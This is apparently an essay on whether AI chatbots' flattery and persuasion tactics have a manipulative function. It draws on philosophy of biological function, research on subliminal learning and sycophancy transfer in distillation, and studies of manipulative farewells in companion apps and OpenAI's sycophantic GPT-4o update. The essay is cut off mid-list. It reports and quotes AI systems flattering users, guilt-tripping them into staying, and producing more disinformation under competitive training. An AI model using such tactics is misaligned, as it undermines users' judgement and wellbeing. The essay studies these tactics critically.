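In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, talks like Davidson, and a lump of muscle in his chest pumps blood. But the lump doesn't descend from earlier hearts, so on a selected-effects theory pumping is not its function. If it stopped, Swampman would die, but on that theory nothing in him would have malfunctioned. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls Swampman "the scariest threat by far" to theories that use selected-effects functions to explain what thoughts represent.

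The blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* reports one of several replies from historical theorists. The philosopher David Papineau compares historical theories of function to the discovery that water is H₂O. We can imagine a different chemical that behaves exactly like water, but that is no evidence that water isn't H₂O. Likewise, a theory of what functions actually are only has to fit things that exist, and Swampman doesn't exist. This reply suits Millikan's theoretical definition better than Neander's analysis of how biologists use the word "function".

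The same post points out that ignoring history also has awkward results. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas particles have probably spelled out "1+1=2" for an instant. If the right structure is enough for meaning, that arrangement of particles was a true statement.

Swampman would also soon acquire a history. His brain would start correcting his thoughts as soon as he looked around. On Garson's theory, a cry that he repeated because it had brought help would acquire a function within the day.

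The equivalent for a chatbot is a file of random numbers that happens to match the trained weights. A model with eight billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, is a string of 128 billion zeros and ones. The chance of producing that string by tossing coins is 1 in 2 to the power of 128 billion, a number about 39 billion digits long. Papineau's reply seems strong enough for that case.

### Functions without a past

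Some philosophers would rather say that Swampman's heart has a function. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait's function is an effect it is now disposed to have, if this disposition improves the creature's chances of survival in its natural habitat. Swampman's heart meets this condition as soon as it starts beating.

*Teleosemantics without Etiology* (Nanay 2014) defends a *modal* account of function, in which a trait's function depends on what would happen if things were slightly different. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing F if its doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness. This allows for malfunction, because a stopped heart would still contribute to fitness if it pumped. To rule out silly functions, Nanay considers only "relatively close" possibilities. Wiggling your ears would help you if it killed approaching predators, but that possibility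 is too remote to give your ears this function. How close a possibility must be depends on what we are trying to explain.

Nanay's main objection to historical theories is about circularity, not Swampman. On those theories, the function of your heart depends on what earlier hearts did, so the theory must first say which things are hearts. If hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood, the definition is circular. Historical theorists can try to avoid this by defining hearts by descent. However well that works in biology, copied weights are an unusually easy case, because the bank's file came from the company's file and the transfer can be traced.

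Neither alternative applies directly to a chatbot, which has no offspring and doesn't struggle to survive. Staying in use is perhaps its nearest equivalent to fitness. Flattery would then have a manipulative function if it helped keep the chatbot in use by swaying people against their better judgement.

But this substitute again allows accidental effects to count as functions. If the pharmacist's grim face helps keep her in business, frightening customers looks like a function of her expression on both accounts, as it did on Cummins's. This is a worse problem for a definition of manipulation than Swampman is, because cases like the pharmacist's are common.

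### The dilemma for accounts that drop history

Hundertmark's own objection concerns the word "disposed". A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. Anyone who relies on dispositions therefore has to say which conditions count, and Hundertmark argues that both available answers fail.

If the actual conditions count, an animal in a sheltered breeding programme may be unable to do anything that affects its fitness, because its keepers decide whether it breeds. On Nanay's theory, the mental states that guide its movements would then no longer represent anything, even though it still reaches for food and avoids walls.

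Suppose instead that only standard conditions count, with a healthy body and a suitable environment. We then have to define "healthy" and "suitable". The natural answer is that they mean what the creature's design requires, but in biology design comes from selection, so the account again depends on history.

Hundertmark is discussing what mental states represent, but the dilemma also applies to chatbots. If the company decides to shut its chatbot down next month, whatever users think of it, flattery can no longer help keep it in use. If actual conditions count, the flattery then loses its function, even though users still get the same replies. A defender could say that a chatbot awaiting shutdown isn't in standard conditions, but the obvious candidates for standard conditions are the ones in which the company trained it.

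Hundertmark leaves room for an account of standard conditions that doesn't mention history, and thinks it more promising to rely on the dispositions of whole types of trait. For software, a manual can state the conditions in which a product should work, but those conditions come from somebody's intentions, and the functional account was supposed to cover manipulation that nobody intended.

### How recent must the selection be?

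According to Peter Godfrey-Smith's *modern history* theory, a trait's function is whatever explains why selection has maintained it in the recent past. The ancestors of blind cave fish had eyes for seeing. After thousands of generations in the dark, what remains of those eyes no longer has that function, because sight stopped helping to maintain them long ago.

The theory needs a definition of "recently", which matters for a model whose training has stopped. Suppose the company removes the thumbs-up button and freezes the weights, and ten years later the chatbot still flatters people. If recency is measured in years, the selection is old, and the flattery may have lost its function.

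It seems better to count rounds of selection than years. In a dark cave, unused eyes degenerate as harmful mutations build up, so if a population still has good eyes, something must have maintained them recently. A stored file doesn't degenerate this way. The last round of training explains the flattery as well after ten years as after ten minutes, so the function can remain long after the selection that produced it has stopped. Counting in years would also mean that a company could stop its chatbot from counting as manipulative just by waiting.

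A new round of training may change whether a copy keeps the function. Suppose a tax adviser fine-tunes a copy of the chatbot and rewards only correct figures. The copy learns tax law but still tells anxious clients to trust their excellent head for business. If the praise earned nothing in the new training, it is like the eyes of fish that have just entered the cave. Under older historical theories it keeps its function, but under the modern history theory the function is probably fading or gone. If the praise also helped to earn reward in the new training, it has a function under both.

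The two-part definition of manipulation sets no time limit. Earlier successes still help explain the tax chatbot's praise, because the new training left the old habit in place.

### Five models

The table compares what the theories imply, assuming that the original model's flattery has a manipulative function. For the dispositional and modal accounts, "helps" means that swaying people against their judgement helps keep the model in use.

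| Model | Selected effects, with no time limit | Modern history | Dispositional (Bigelow and Pargetter) | Modal (Nanay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it helps where the copy is used | Yes, if it would help in close possibilities |
| Model distilled from the original | Yes, if the tactic was copied | Yes, if the tactic was copied and the selection is recent | Yes, if the student does it and it helps | Yes, if it would help |
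| Model fine-tuned for a new purpose, with the old tactic left over | Yes | Only if the new training also favoured the tactic, or came too recently to matter | Yes, if it helps in the new job | Yes, if it would help in the new job |
| Frozen model whose reward has stopped | Yes | Yes, counting in rounds of selection | Yes, for as long as it helps | Yes, if it would help |
| Weights identical by chance | No | No | Yes, if it helps | Yes, if it would help |

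On the accounts that ignore history, an exact copy and its original can differ in function. If the bank's customers are so sceptical that flattery only annoys them, the bank's copy lacks the function on the dispositional account, while the company's original keeps it. On historical theories, the two models don't differ in function, which seems right if the question is why they flatter people.

### What a copy preserves

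Copying a model's weights looks like inheritance, but is more exact than biological inheritance because the copy has exactly the same mechanism as the original. It also meets Millikan's requirement that a copy would have been different if the original had been different. If the company's customers had rewarded candour, the bank would have received a candid model.

Flattery can keep its function in a copied model even though the copying program would have copied any other file as faithfully, because selection and copying don't have to happen in the same step. Cells also copy DNA regardless of what its genes do. Hearts have functions because selection acted on earlier hearts and copying passed on the result.

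*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may receive only text, so it has to build its own mechanism for producing the behavior it copies. Suppose the teacher learned to find whatever a user doubts and make the doubt feel foolish. A student trained on a few thousand of its replies might learn only to open with a compliment, copying some of the flattery without the capacity that produced it. A new tactic inherits a derived function from the mechanism behind it. The teacher's first attempt at a guilt trip might therefore inherit one, but this student's would not, because the student lacks the teacher's mechanism.

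In some versions of distillation, the student writes its own replies and the teacher scores them word by word. This trial and error looks more like selection, but it selects for resemblance to the teacher. A flattering reply scores well because the teacher would have written it, whether or not it would sway anyone. Any manipulative function still has to come from the teacher's training history.

The same reasoning applies to phrases a model picks up in pre-training, such as a salesman's "only two left at this price". The phrase can keep its manipulative function when the model writes it on a sales page, but not when a character says it in a novel the model writes, where it serves to portray a salesman.

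### A fondness for owls

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a distilled student model can learn more than its training examples show, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named that animal more often than it had before training.

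The transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If the two start from the same weights, under certain conditions, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, that the odd numbers lead the student to the same bias only if its internal structure links the two as the teacher's does.

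Later experiments have made the conditions less clear. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied training with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given at the start of a conversation. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% without it.

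But Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found the effect when they trained all the weights. They added a fixed pattern, called a *steering vector*, to the teacher's internal activity instead of telling the teacher what to love. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found transfer without LoRA, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs.

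A shared starting point therefore isn't strictly necessary, but it makes a big difference when the student sees only numbers. In the Pythia models that Tang and colleagues used most, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher came to favour the target animal more than any control student did. The median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% of students passed that threshold, and the median increase was less than one point.

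Student models learn much faster from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word than from the chosen word alone. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) recovered a teacher's steering vector almost exactly from a few hundred examples with probabilities, but much less accurately from tens of thousands of examples without them.

#### Tactics, not just tastes

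Manipulation usually depends on context, unlike a simple, harmless trait such as a fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and it did so for 95.5% of such prompts. Students trained on number lists generated by the teacher, which contained no names or French, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. So a student can learn when to do something from data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour, though much more weakly than the teacher. In the same study's test across different base models, skill at counting letters did not transfer at all.

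A student model can also pick up a disposition from its teacher's answers to ordinary questions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one teacher model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people when avoiding it conflicted with a business goal. Both versions answered the same science questions, and Tang and Yen trained student models only on the correct answers. One student, built on a different base model, avoided harm in 59% of test scenarios after training on the cautious teacher's answers and in 31% after training on the other's. A student from another model family avoided harm in 52% and 28% of scenarios, respectively. The effect was weaker and less consistent with a second family of teachers.

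This comparison comes close to Millikan's test for copying because the two teachers started as the same model, and changing the teacher's disposition changed the student's too. The comparison also bears on the model fine-tuned for a new purpose, because Tang and Yen gave some students further preference training for safety. The student of the harm-accepting teacher improved from 31% to 39%, and the student of an unaltered teacher improved from 46% to 52%, so the gap between them narrowed only from 15 points to 13.

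The evidence closest to manipulation concerns sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. In OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. (Yang and colleagues found only a small rise at this stage in their opinion test, which measures agreement with a user's views.)

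In much of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the "preferred" replies and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the "rejected" ones. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in to users. When Blank and colleagues trained on this part of the data alone, the student gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that training favoured the tiny model's replies.

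They found no example in the data of a model giving up a correct answer under pressure. When just one reply in a pair accepted a user's false assumption, it was the preferred reply only about a tenth of the time, so this training doesn't seem to have selected for agreeing with mistaken users. The labels depended only on which model had written the reply, so the reward could not have come from anyone's reaction to the agreement.

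If the student's sycophancy has a manipulative function, that function must therefore come from Qwen3-32B. For that to be true, earlier training must have favoured the large model's sycophancy because of its influence on people, which nobody has shown. The student must also have copied the sycophancy itself, rather than a broader feature of capable models that brings sycophancy with it. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio of their sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate quite well, but larger teachers were often both more capable and more sycophantic, so this comparison can't show which of these the student copied.

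#### The same mechanism?

Students sometimes also acquire part of the teacher's mechanism. In Morgulis and Hewitt's experiments, training on the numbers shifted the student's internal activity in the direction of the teacher's steering vector, mainly in the layers where they had added it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that this is how the effect generally works. But Dubiński and colleagues found that no single vector they could construct reproduced everything their students had learned, so a student may learn something more complicated.

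Internal similarity is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students' internal representations of images moved towards owls whether the teacher loved owls or hated them. When asked for a favourite, students of the owl-loving teacher named owls 9% of the time, while students of the owl-hating teacher never did. Someone who found the teacher's "flattery" pattern in a student would therefore still have to test whether the student flatters people.

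### Identical behaviour, different functions

Two chatbots could give the nurse the same flattering reply 69% of the time but have learned to do it differently. The first learned it because customers approved of flattery. The second learned it from a large collection of gushing fan letters, and nobody's reaction to flattery affected its training or the spread of those letters. On the historical account, only the first chatbot's flattery is manipulative. The nurse couldn't tell the two apart, and if they behave identically in every conversation, no test of their replies could distinguish them.

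Papineau's reply doesn't help here, because developers could easily build both. The historical theorist's best answer is to accept that the two are equally dangerous to the nurse, but argue that their functions can still differ. A function explains why a behaviour is there, and things that are now alike can have different explanations. In the same way, a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from.

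The explanation also helps predict what would happen if both companies removed the flattery and then resumed their usual training. The first company's customers will probably bring it back, or reward some other way of getting the same approval, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking chatbot's lies. The second company's flattery should not return unless more fan letters get into the data.

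In practice, "identical behaviour" also means only that the two chatbots behaved the same way in the tests someone has run. Training on approval may have taught the first chatbot to look for gullible users, while the second gushes at everyone. A tester who knows how the first was trained has a reason to test it on gullible users.

The historical theorist should concede that if two models had identical weights and neither was trained again, their histories would make no difference to what they did next. Anyone who only wants to protect the bank's customers can test the bank's copy and ignore its past. But the bank would need the company's training records to find out whether the copy's flattery has a manipulative function. For a distilled model, it would also need the teacher model's training records.

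## Can markets and A/B tests produce manipulation that nobody designed?

Training is one of several processes that keep whatever succeeds in influencing people. Companies also test messages on their users, choose between versions of a model and compete with each other. Any of these could preserve a tactic that manipulates people, even if nobody intended it to.

The philosophers Allen Wood and Marcia Baron disagree about an older version of this idea. Wood, who defines manipulation by its effect on people's decision-making, holds that advertising and markets manipulate people whether or not there is a manipulator behind them. Baron replies that the advertisers do the manipulating. On her account, to count as manipulating, they need only aim to influence people and be reckless about the means. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, are closer to Wood. They argue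 that the complaint about manipulation is stronger against the whole structure of automated influence than against single interactions.

Baron's reply works well for an advertisement whose author knows how it affects people, but less well for a practice that sellers keep because it is profitable, without knowing why.

### Profit without a plan

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that competition selects firms by their results, not their motives. Firms that make a profit survive, whether they made it by luck or by planning, and firms that make losses disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes too,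 although no traveller has changed route.

Alchian accepted that businesspeople plan, but he argued that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary" for economists to predict which practices will spread. Firms also copy what successful firms have in common, and Alchian thought that many conventions had begun this way, including ideas about "proper" advertising. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

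A slogan could therefore become common because it frightens people into buying, even if its author thought it was funny and its imitators noticed only that it sold. The legal scholar Tamara Piety describes advertising as an experiment on the public, in which sellers try out tactics. "If a tactic works, we get more of it", according to the summary of her article that Public Citizen published.

Alchian doubted that a single firm could find its best practice by trial and error, because conditions change between trials. If a shop changes its slogan in March and sells more in April, the weather may be the cause. An A/B test largely removes this obstacle by trying both versions at the same time on similar people.

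### How an A/B test keeps a guilt trip

Suppose a company runs a companion app, in which people chat with an artificial friend. When a user says goodbye, the friend replies, "Goodbye, talk soon." The company wants people to stay longer, so it runs a test in four steps.

1. A copywriter, or a language model, writes an alternative: "Oh. I'll just wait here on my own, then."
2. Software assigns 200,000 users to the two messages at random, 100,000 to each.
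3. The company counts how many users in each group are still chatting ten minutes after saying goodbye. This count is the *metric*.
4. If the new message does better by more than chance would plausibly explain, every user gets it. Otherwise the company drops it.

The old message keeps 4.0% of users in the app and the new one keeps 4.4%. To see whether this could be luck, the company divides the difference by its standard error:

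z = (0.044 − 0.040) / √(2 × 0.042 × 0.958 / 100,000) ≈ 4.5,

where 0.042 is the share of all the users who stayed and 0.958 is the share who left. If the messages were equally effective, a difference this large would turn up in fewer than one test in 100,000, so the new message ships.

The new wording keeps only four more users in every thousand. Nobody reading the conversations would notice that, and a test with 1,000 users per message would probably miss it too, since z would be about 0.45. But a company with enough users can select for an influence this weak.

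Random assignment also partly solves the problem of telling causes from by-products. The groups differ systematically only in which message they received, so unless the difference is due to chance, the message caused the extra stays. But the test doesn't show how. Users may have stayed out of guilt, and making someone feel guilty is one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's opening examples of a manipulative tactic. Or they may have stayed because a less routine message invited an answer. The company could try a third version without the reproach, such as "Goodbye! I liked hearing about your dog today." If this also kept 4.4% of users, the guilt probably made no difference. If it kept only 4.0%, guilt would be the likelier explanation, and the winning message would have a manipulative function. But a company that cares only about retention has little reason to test the third version.

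Small gains also compound. If ten winning messages in a row each raise retention by 10% relative to the one before, retention grows from 4.0% to 10.4%, a factor of about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). Each new version might add only a sigh or a question, and a different employee might approve each one. The companion can therefore end up begging without anyone having decided that it should, or having compared the tenth message with the first.

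The process can also get stuck. Alchian compares trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach a higher one. A test can only choose among the messages that someone, or some program, has written, so a company that keeps adjusting its guilt trips may make them more effective but never discover that an honest reason to come back would have worked better.

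### Goodbyes in real companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when a user leaves. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were:

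- 59.0% on PolyBuzz,
- 57.0% on Talkie,
- 31.0% on Replika,
- 26.5% on Character.ai, and
- 13.5% on Chai.

The sixth app, Flourish, produced none.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one taken from the apps. A separate group read a short exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to stop using such an app.

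| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Further messages the participant sent | Inclination to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
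| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell, so an A/B test with this metric would have favoured any of them over it. Participants' ratings of their feelings suggest that they continued out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment or guilt. The promise of "one more thing" worked through curiosity, and would presumably have worked even if the companion had nothing worth saying, so it seems to meet the influence condition.

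Much of the extra activity came from people who were still trying to leave. In about three quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant said again that they were leaving. Many participants were polite, while others wrote things like "weirdo...". When success is measured by the number of messages, a complaint or a second goodbye counts as a success.

It is unclear whether the apps' farewells became common through selection of this kind. De Freitas and colleagues say the farewells could come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning, and that the designers may not know how common they are. Their figures give some reason to doubt selection, because the two most common tactics in the apps were the two least effective at keeping participants. Direct competition between the five tactics should have made "one more thing" the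 most common.

However, the participants had only just started talking to their companion. According to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), De Freitas found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with theirs. An appeal to loneliness may work much better on those users. On the other hand, a model could simply have learned clinging farewells from romantic fiction.

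Commercial pressure might explain why Flourish differs from the other five apps, but Flourish is only one case. It is a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. The other five don't follow a simple pattern. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, and they include both the highest and the lowest rates of the five.

The ratings in the last column suggest that the choice of metric strongly affects which tactics a company would keep. If it counted how many users left over several months, it would probably drop the companion that grabs people's arms. It might well keep "one more thing", which participants rated as more manipulative than the neutral reply but which didn't make them more inclined to quit. Optimising for a longer-term metric would then remove only the manipulation that people resent. In the announcement of a talk on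 the same research, De Freitas (2026) calls the moment of leaving "commercially exploitable".

### When whole models compete

Companies can also run A/B tests on entire versions of a model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was so sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

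Users' reactions had influenced the update at two stages. One was training, when OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI also used users' reactions to help decide which version of ChatGPT to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe this stage in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, a version that employees called HH performed best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come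 back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it.

HH's win doesn't show that the A/B test selected *for* flattery. The versions differed in many ways, and users may have come back because HH remembered more about them or gave better answers. Flattery could have spread with these improvements, as a gene can spread because it sits near a useful one. A test that compares two farewell messages doesn't have this problem, because only the message differs.

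OpenAI's next step was a clearer case of hitchhiking. It went back to a version from March called GG. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was also better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains, so GG's sycophancy stayed in use along with them.

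There is better evidence of selection in HH's training. Teams at OpenAI reviewed how they had made HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which suggests that training had selected for pleasing people. It is less certain that training had selected for degrading their judgement, because OpenAI's published account doesn't separate users who were taken in by the praise from users who merely enjoyed it.

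Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. Nothing suggests that the crises helped any version win, so if the chatbot contributed to them, they were side effects of whatever selection had favoured. But some users came back every day for many hours, and a company that measures daily returns would count that as a success.

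### When companies compete

Selection could also act on companies. Suppose every company with a companion app truthfully says it never changes its app's farewells. If clinging farewells keep people in the app and so earn more money, the companies that have them will grow faster, and the average user will meet more of them even though no company has changed anything. Alchian made the same argument about wages. Every employer might deny cutting staff when wages rise, but firms that use less labour would have lower costs and be more likely to survive.

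This kind of selection is much less precise than an A/B test, because apps also differ in price, characters and marketing, and there are few of them. Luck matters too, as Alchian showed with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. Those pairs lasted only by luck, and a company that has lasted ten years may have done so too. Rivals that copy its farewells may therefore be copying something that didn't help it.

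Alchian also stressed that a company needs only some profit to survive, not the maximum profit. An honest app can therefore last as long as it covers its costs. Competition makes manipulation hard to avoid only if honest companies would lose money, or if their owners demand faster growth than they can achieve honestly.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen and Llama, with 8 billion weights each, to compete for a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. A model wrote two versions of each text, twenty simulated people chose between them, and training made the model more likely to write the version most of them chose. One of the two training methods also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. The trained models generally won more comparisons than the originals, and usually produced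 more false or harmful content.

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest increase, 189%, but it rose only from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training method.

No companies go out of business in this simulation, so the selection acts on the texts. El and Zou call the misbehaviour a by-product of competition, and for the sales pitches this may be true in the strict sense that misrepresentation contributed little to the wins. After training with comments, Llama won 55.9% of comparisons with its original version, 5.9 points more than an even split. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points. Most of the improvement must have come from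 something else. The improvement wasn't limited to simulated customers, because real people chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

One training method raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% but hardly changed its sales, so false claims can't have been winning many customers there either. Falsehood could have been selected for more strongly in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 3.1 points and the model's share of wins by 7.5. False claims could have produced a substantial part of that gain, though the figures don't show that they did.

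Competition between companies can also favor different behavior from an A/B test that counts messages. An AI companion that role-plays grabbing users' arms when they try to leave gets more messages than one that says goodbye politely, so it would win the test. But if it drives customers away over the following year, the company that ships it may lose to a competitor without it.

However, managers can act before the market decides. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Here people noticed the competition and made plans in response, which strengthens Baron's reply.

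### Did the people who chose the metric design the tactic?

Someone has to start each of these processes, choose the metric, set up the test and decide what happens to the winner. This makes an A/B test more like dog breeding than natural selection. Perhaps, then, a winning message has its function because of what the people in charge intended, and selection was only their tool.

People can select for things they don't intend, though. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for breeders who gradually changed a breed without meaning to, just by keeping their best animals. What a manager's intention can explain depends on what she knows.

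Suppose the manager of the companion app reads the new farewell, realises that it keeps users from leaving by making them feel guilty, and ships it for that reason. The message is then manipulative by design, and Baron is right that a person is doing the manipulating. The message also has a manipulative function by selection, because it won the A/B test by making users feel guilty.

Now suppose she sees only "Version B: 4.4%" before approving the message. Her intention gives it only the function of keeping people, as a bare instruction to reduce cancellations would. Her approval can't explain why the app now uses a guilt trip instead of an honest message, because she would have approved either with the same score. The app uses the guilt trip because guilt kept users from cancelling. If software writes the versions and ships the winners without showing them to anyone, intentions explain even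 less.

Baron can reply that the manager is still reckless about how the app keeps people. This seems right if she knows that messages sometimes win tests by making people feel bad, as anyone in her business who has read De Freitas and colleagues' findings does. But recklessness normally involves ignoring a known risk. If she reasonably believes that the test contains only friendly goodbyes, she is careless at most. Baron would then have to say that nobody manipulates the users, even though they receive the same guilt trip for the same reason.

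Intentions alone, then, can give a tactic a manipulative function only if the people in charge know roughly how it sways people and keep it for that reason. They are reckless only if they at least know that it might work that way.

It is harder to say what the people at OpenAI knew. OpenAI says its expert testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some had said only that the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. They also quote Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, saying that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If the people who approved HH had heard these warnings, their decision seems reckless.

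That still wouldn't make flattery part of the design. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and a spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The replies were designed to help people. If some also had the function of swaying people through flattery, that function came from the ratings.

People can learn what a tactic does after they have released it. If a company discovers why its farewell message works and keeps it for that reason, the message has a function by design as well as the one selection gave it, even if the wording stays the same. But a company can know about an effect without keeping the tactic because of it. OpenAI went back to GG for its mathematics, science and coding, despite its sycophancy.

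## What does function add to effects, incentives and plans?

Testing whether a tactic has a manipulative function can require training records, earlier versions of the model and several experiments. It would be simpler to define manipulation by its effects on people, by what training rewards, or by what the system is trying to do. Researchers have developed all three ideas, though not always as complete definitions.

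Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* defines manipulation by its effects. An AI system's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those with all the available relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney wants to hold AI-generated content to stricter standards than we usually apply to people. This definition suits that purpose because nobody has to examine the system's internal workings or its past to apply it.

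*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses incentives, intent, covertness and harm as possible ingredients of manipulation. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. To find incentives, Carroll and colleagues suggest drawing a causal diagram and looking for paths from the system's action to its reward. For example, if a system's message causes fear, the fear leads to a sale, and the sale increases the system's reward, then the system has an incentive to cause fear. They don't settle on a definition of manipulation, and they don't think incentives alone would be enough for one.

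The third idea is that a manipulator has a goal or a plan. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of intention that can apply to machines. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob could get the money without a fire, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it is only a side effect.

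Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, starts from the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing a belief that one knows or believes to be false. He replaces human beliefs and desires with internal states simple enough for a thermostat to have. One state tracks the temperature, another sets a target, and together they turn the heating on or off. On his definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it represents a claim as false, has a desire-like state aimed at them believing the claim, represents its behaviour as a way of getting them to believe it, and succeeds because of these states.

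*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) requires less for a system to have the capacity to deceive. The system only has to be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems with this capacity can differ in skilfulness, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and awareness of their situation. According to Thormann, Dung counts something as a goal if ascribing it helps to explain or predict what the system does, so a goal need not be a distinct state inside the system.

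### Five ways to frighten a customer

Suppose a garage uses a chatbot to sell tyres. In all but the fourth case below, its training rewarded completed sales. One way to sell tyres is to tell customers to picture their children in the back seat as the car skids. This frightens people whose tyres are fine as much as people whose tyres are worn, so it is the kind of influence that manipulation requires.

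1. The chatbot gives a customer the garage's address. His friend once crashed in that street, and in his fright he buys tyres he doesn't need.
2. The line about children would have sold tyres, but the chatbot never tried it in training and doesn't use it now.
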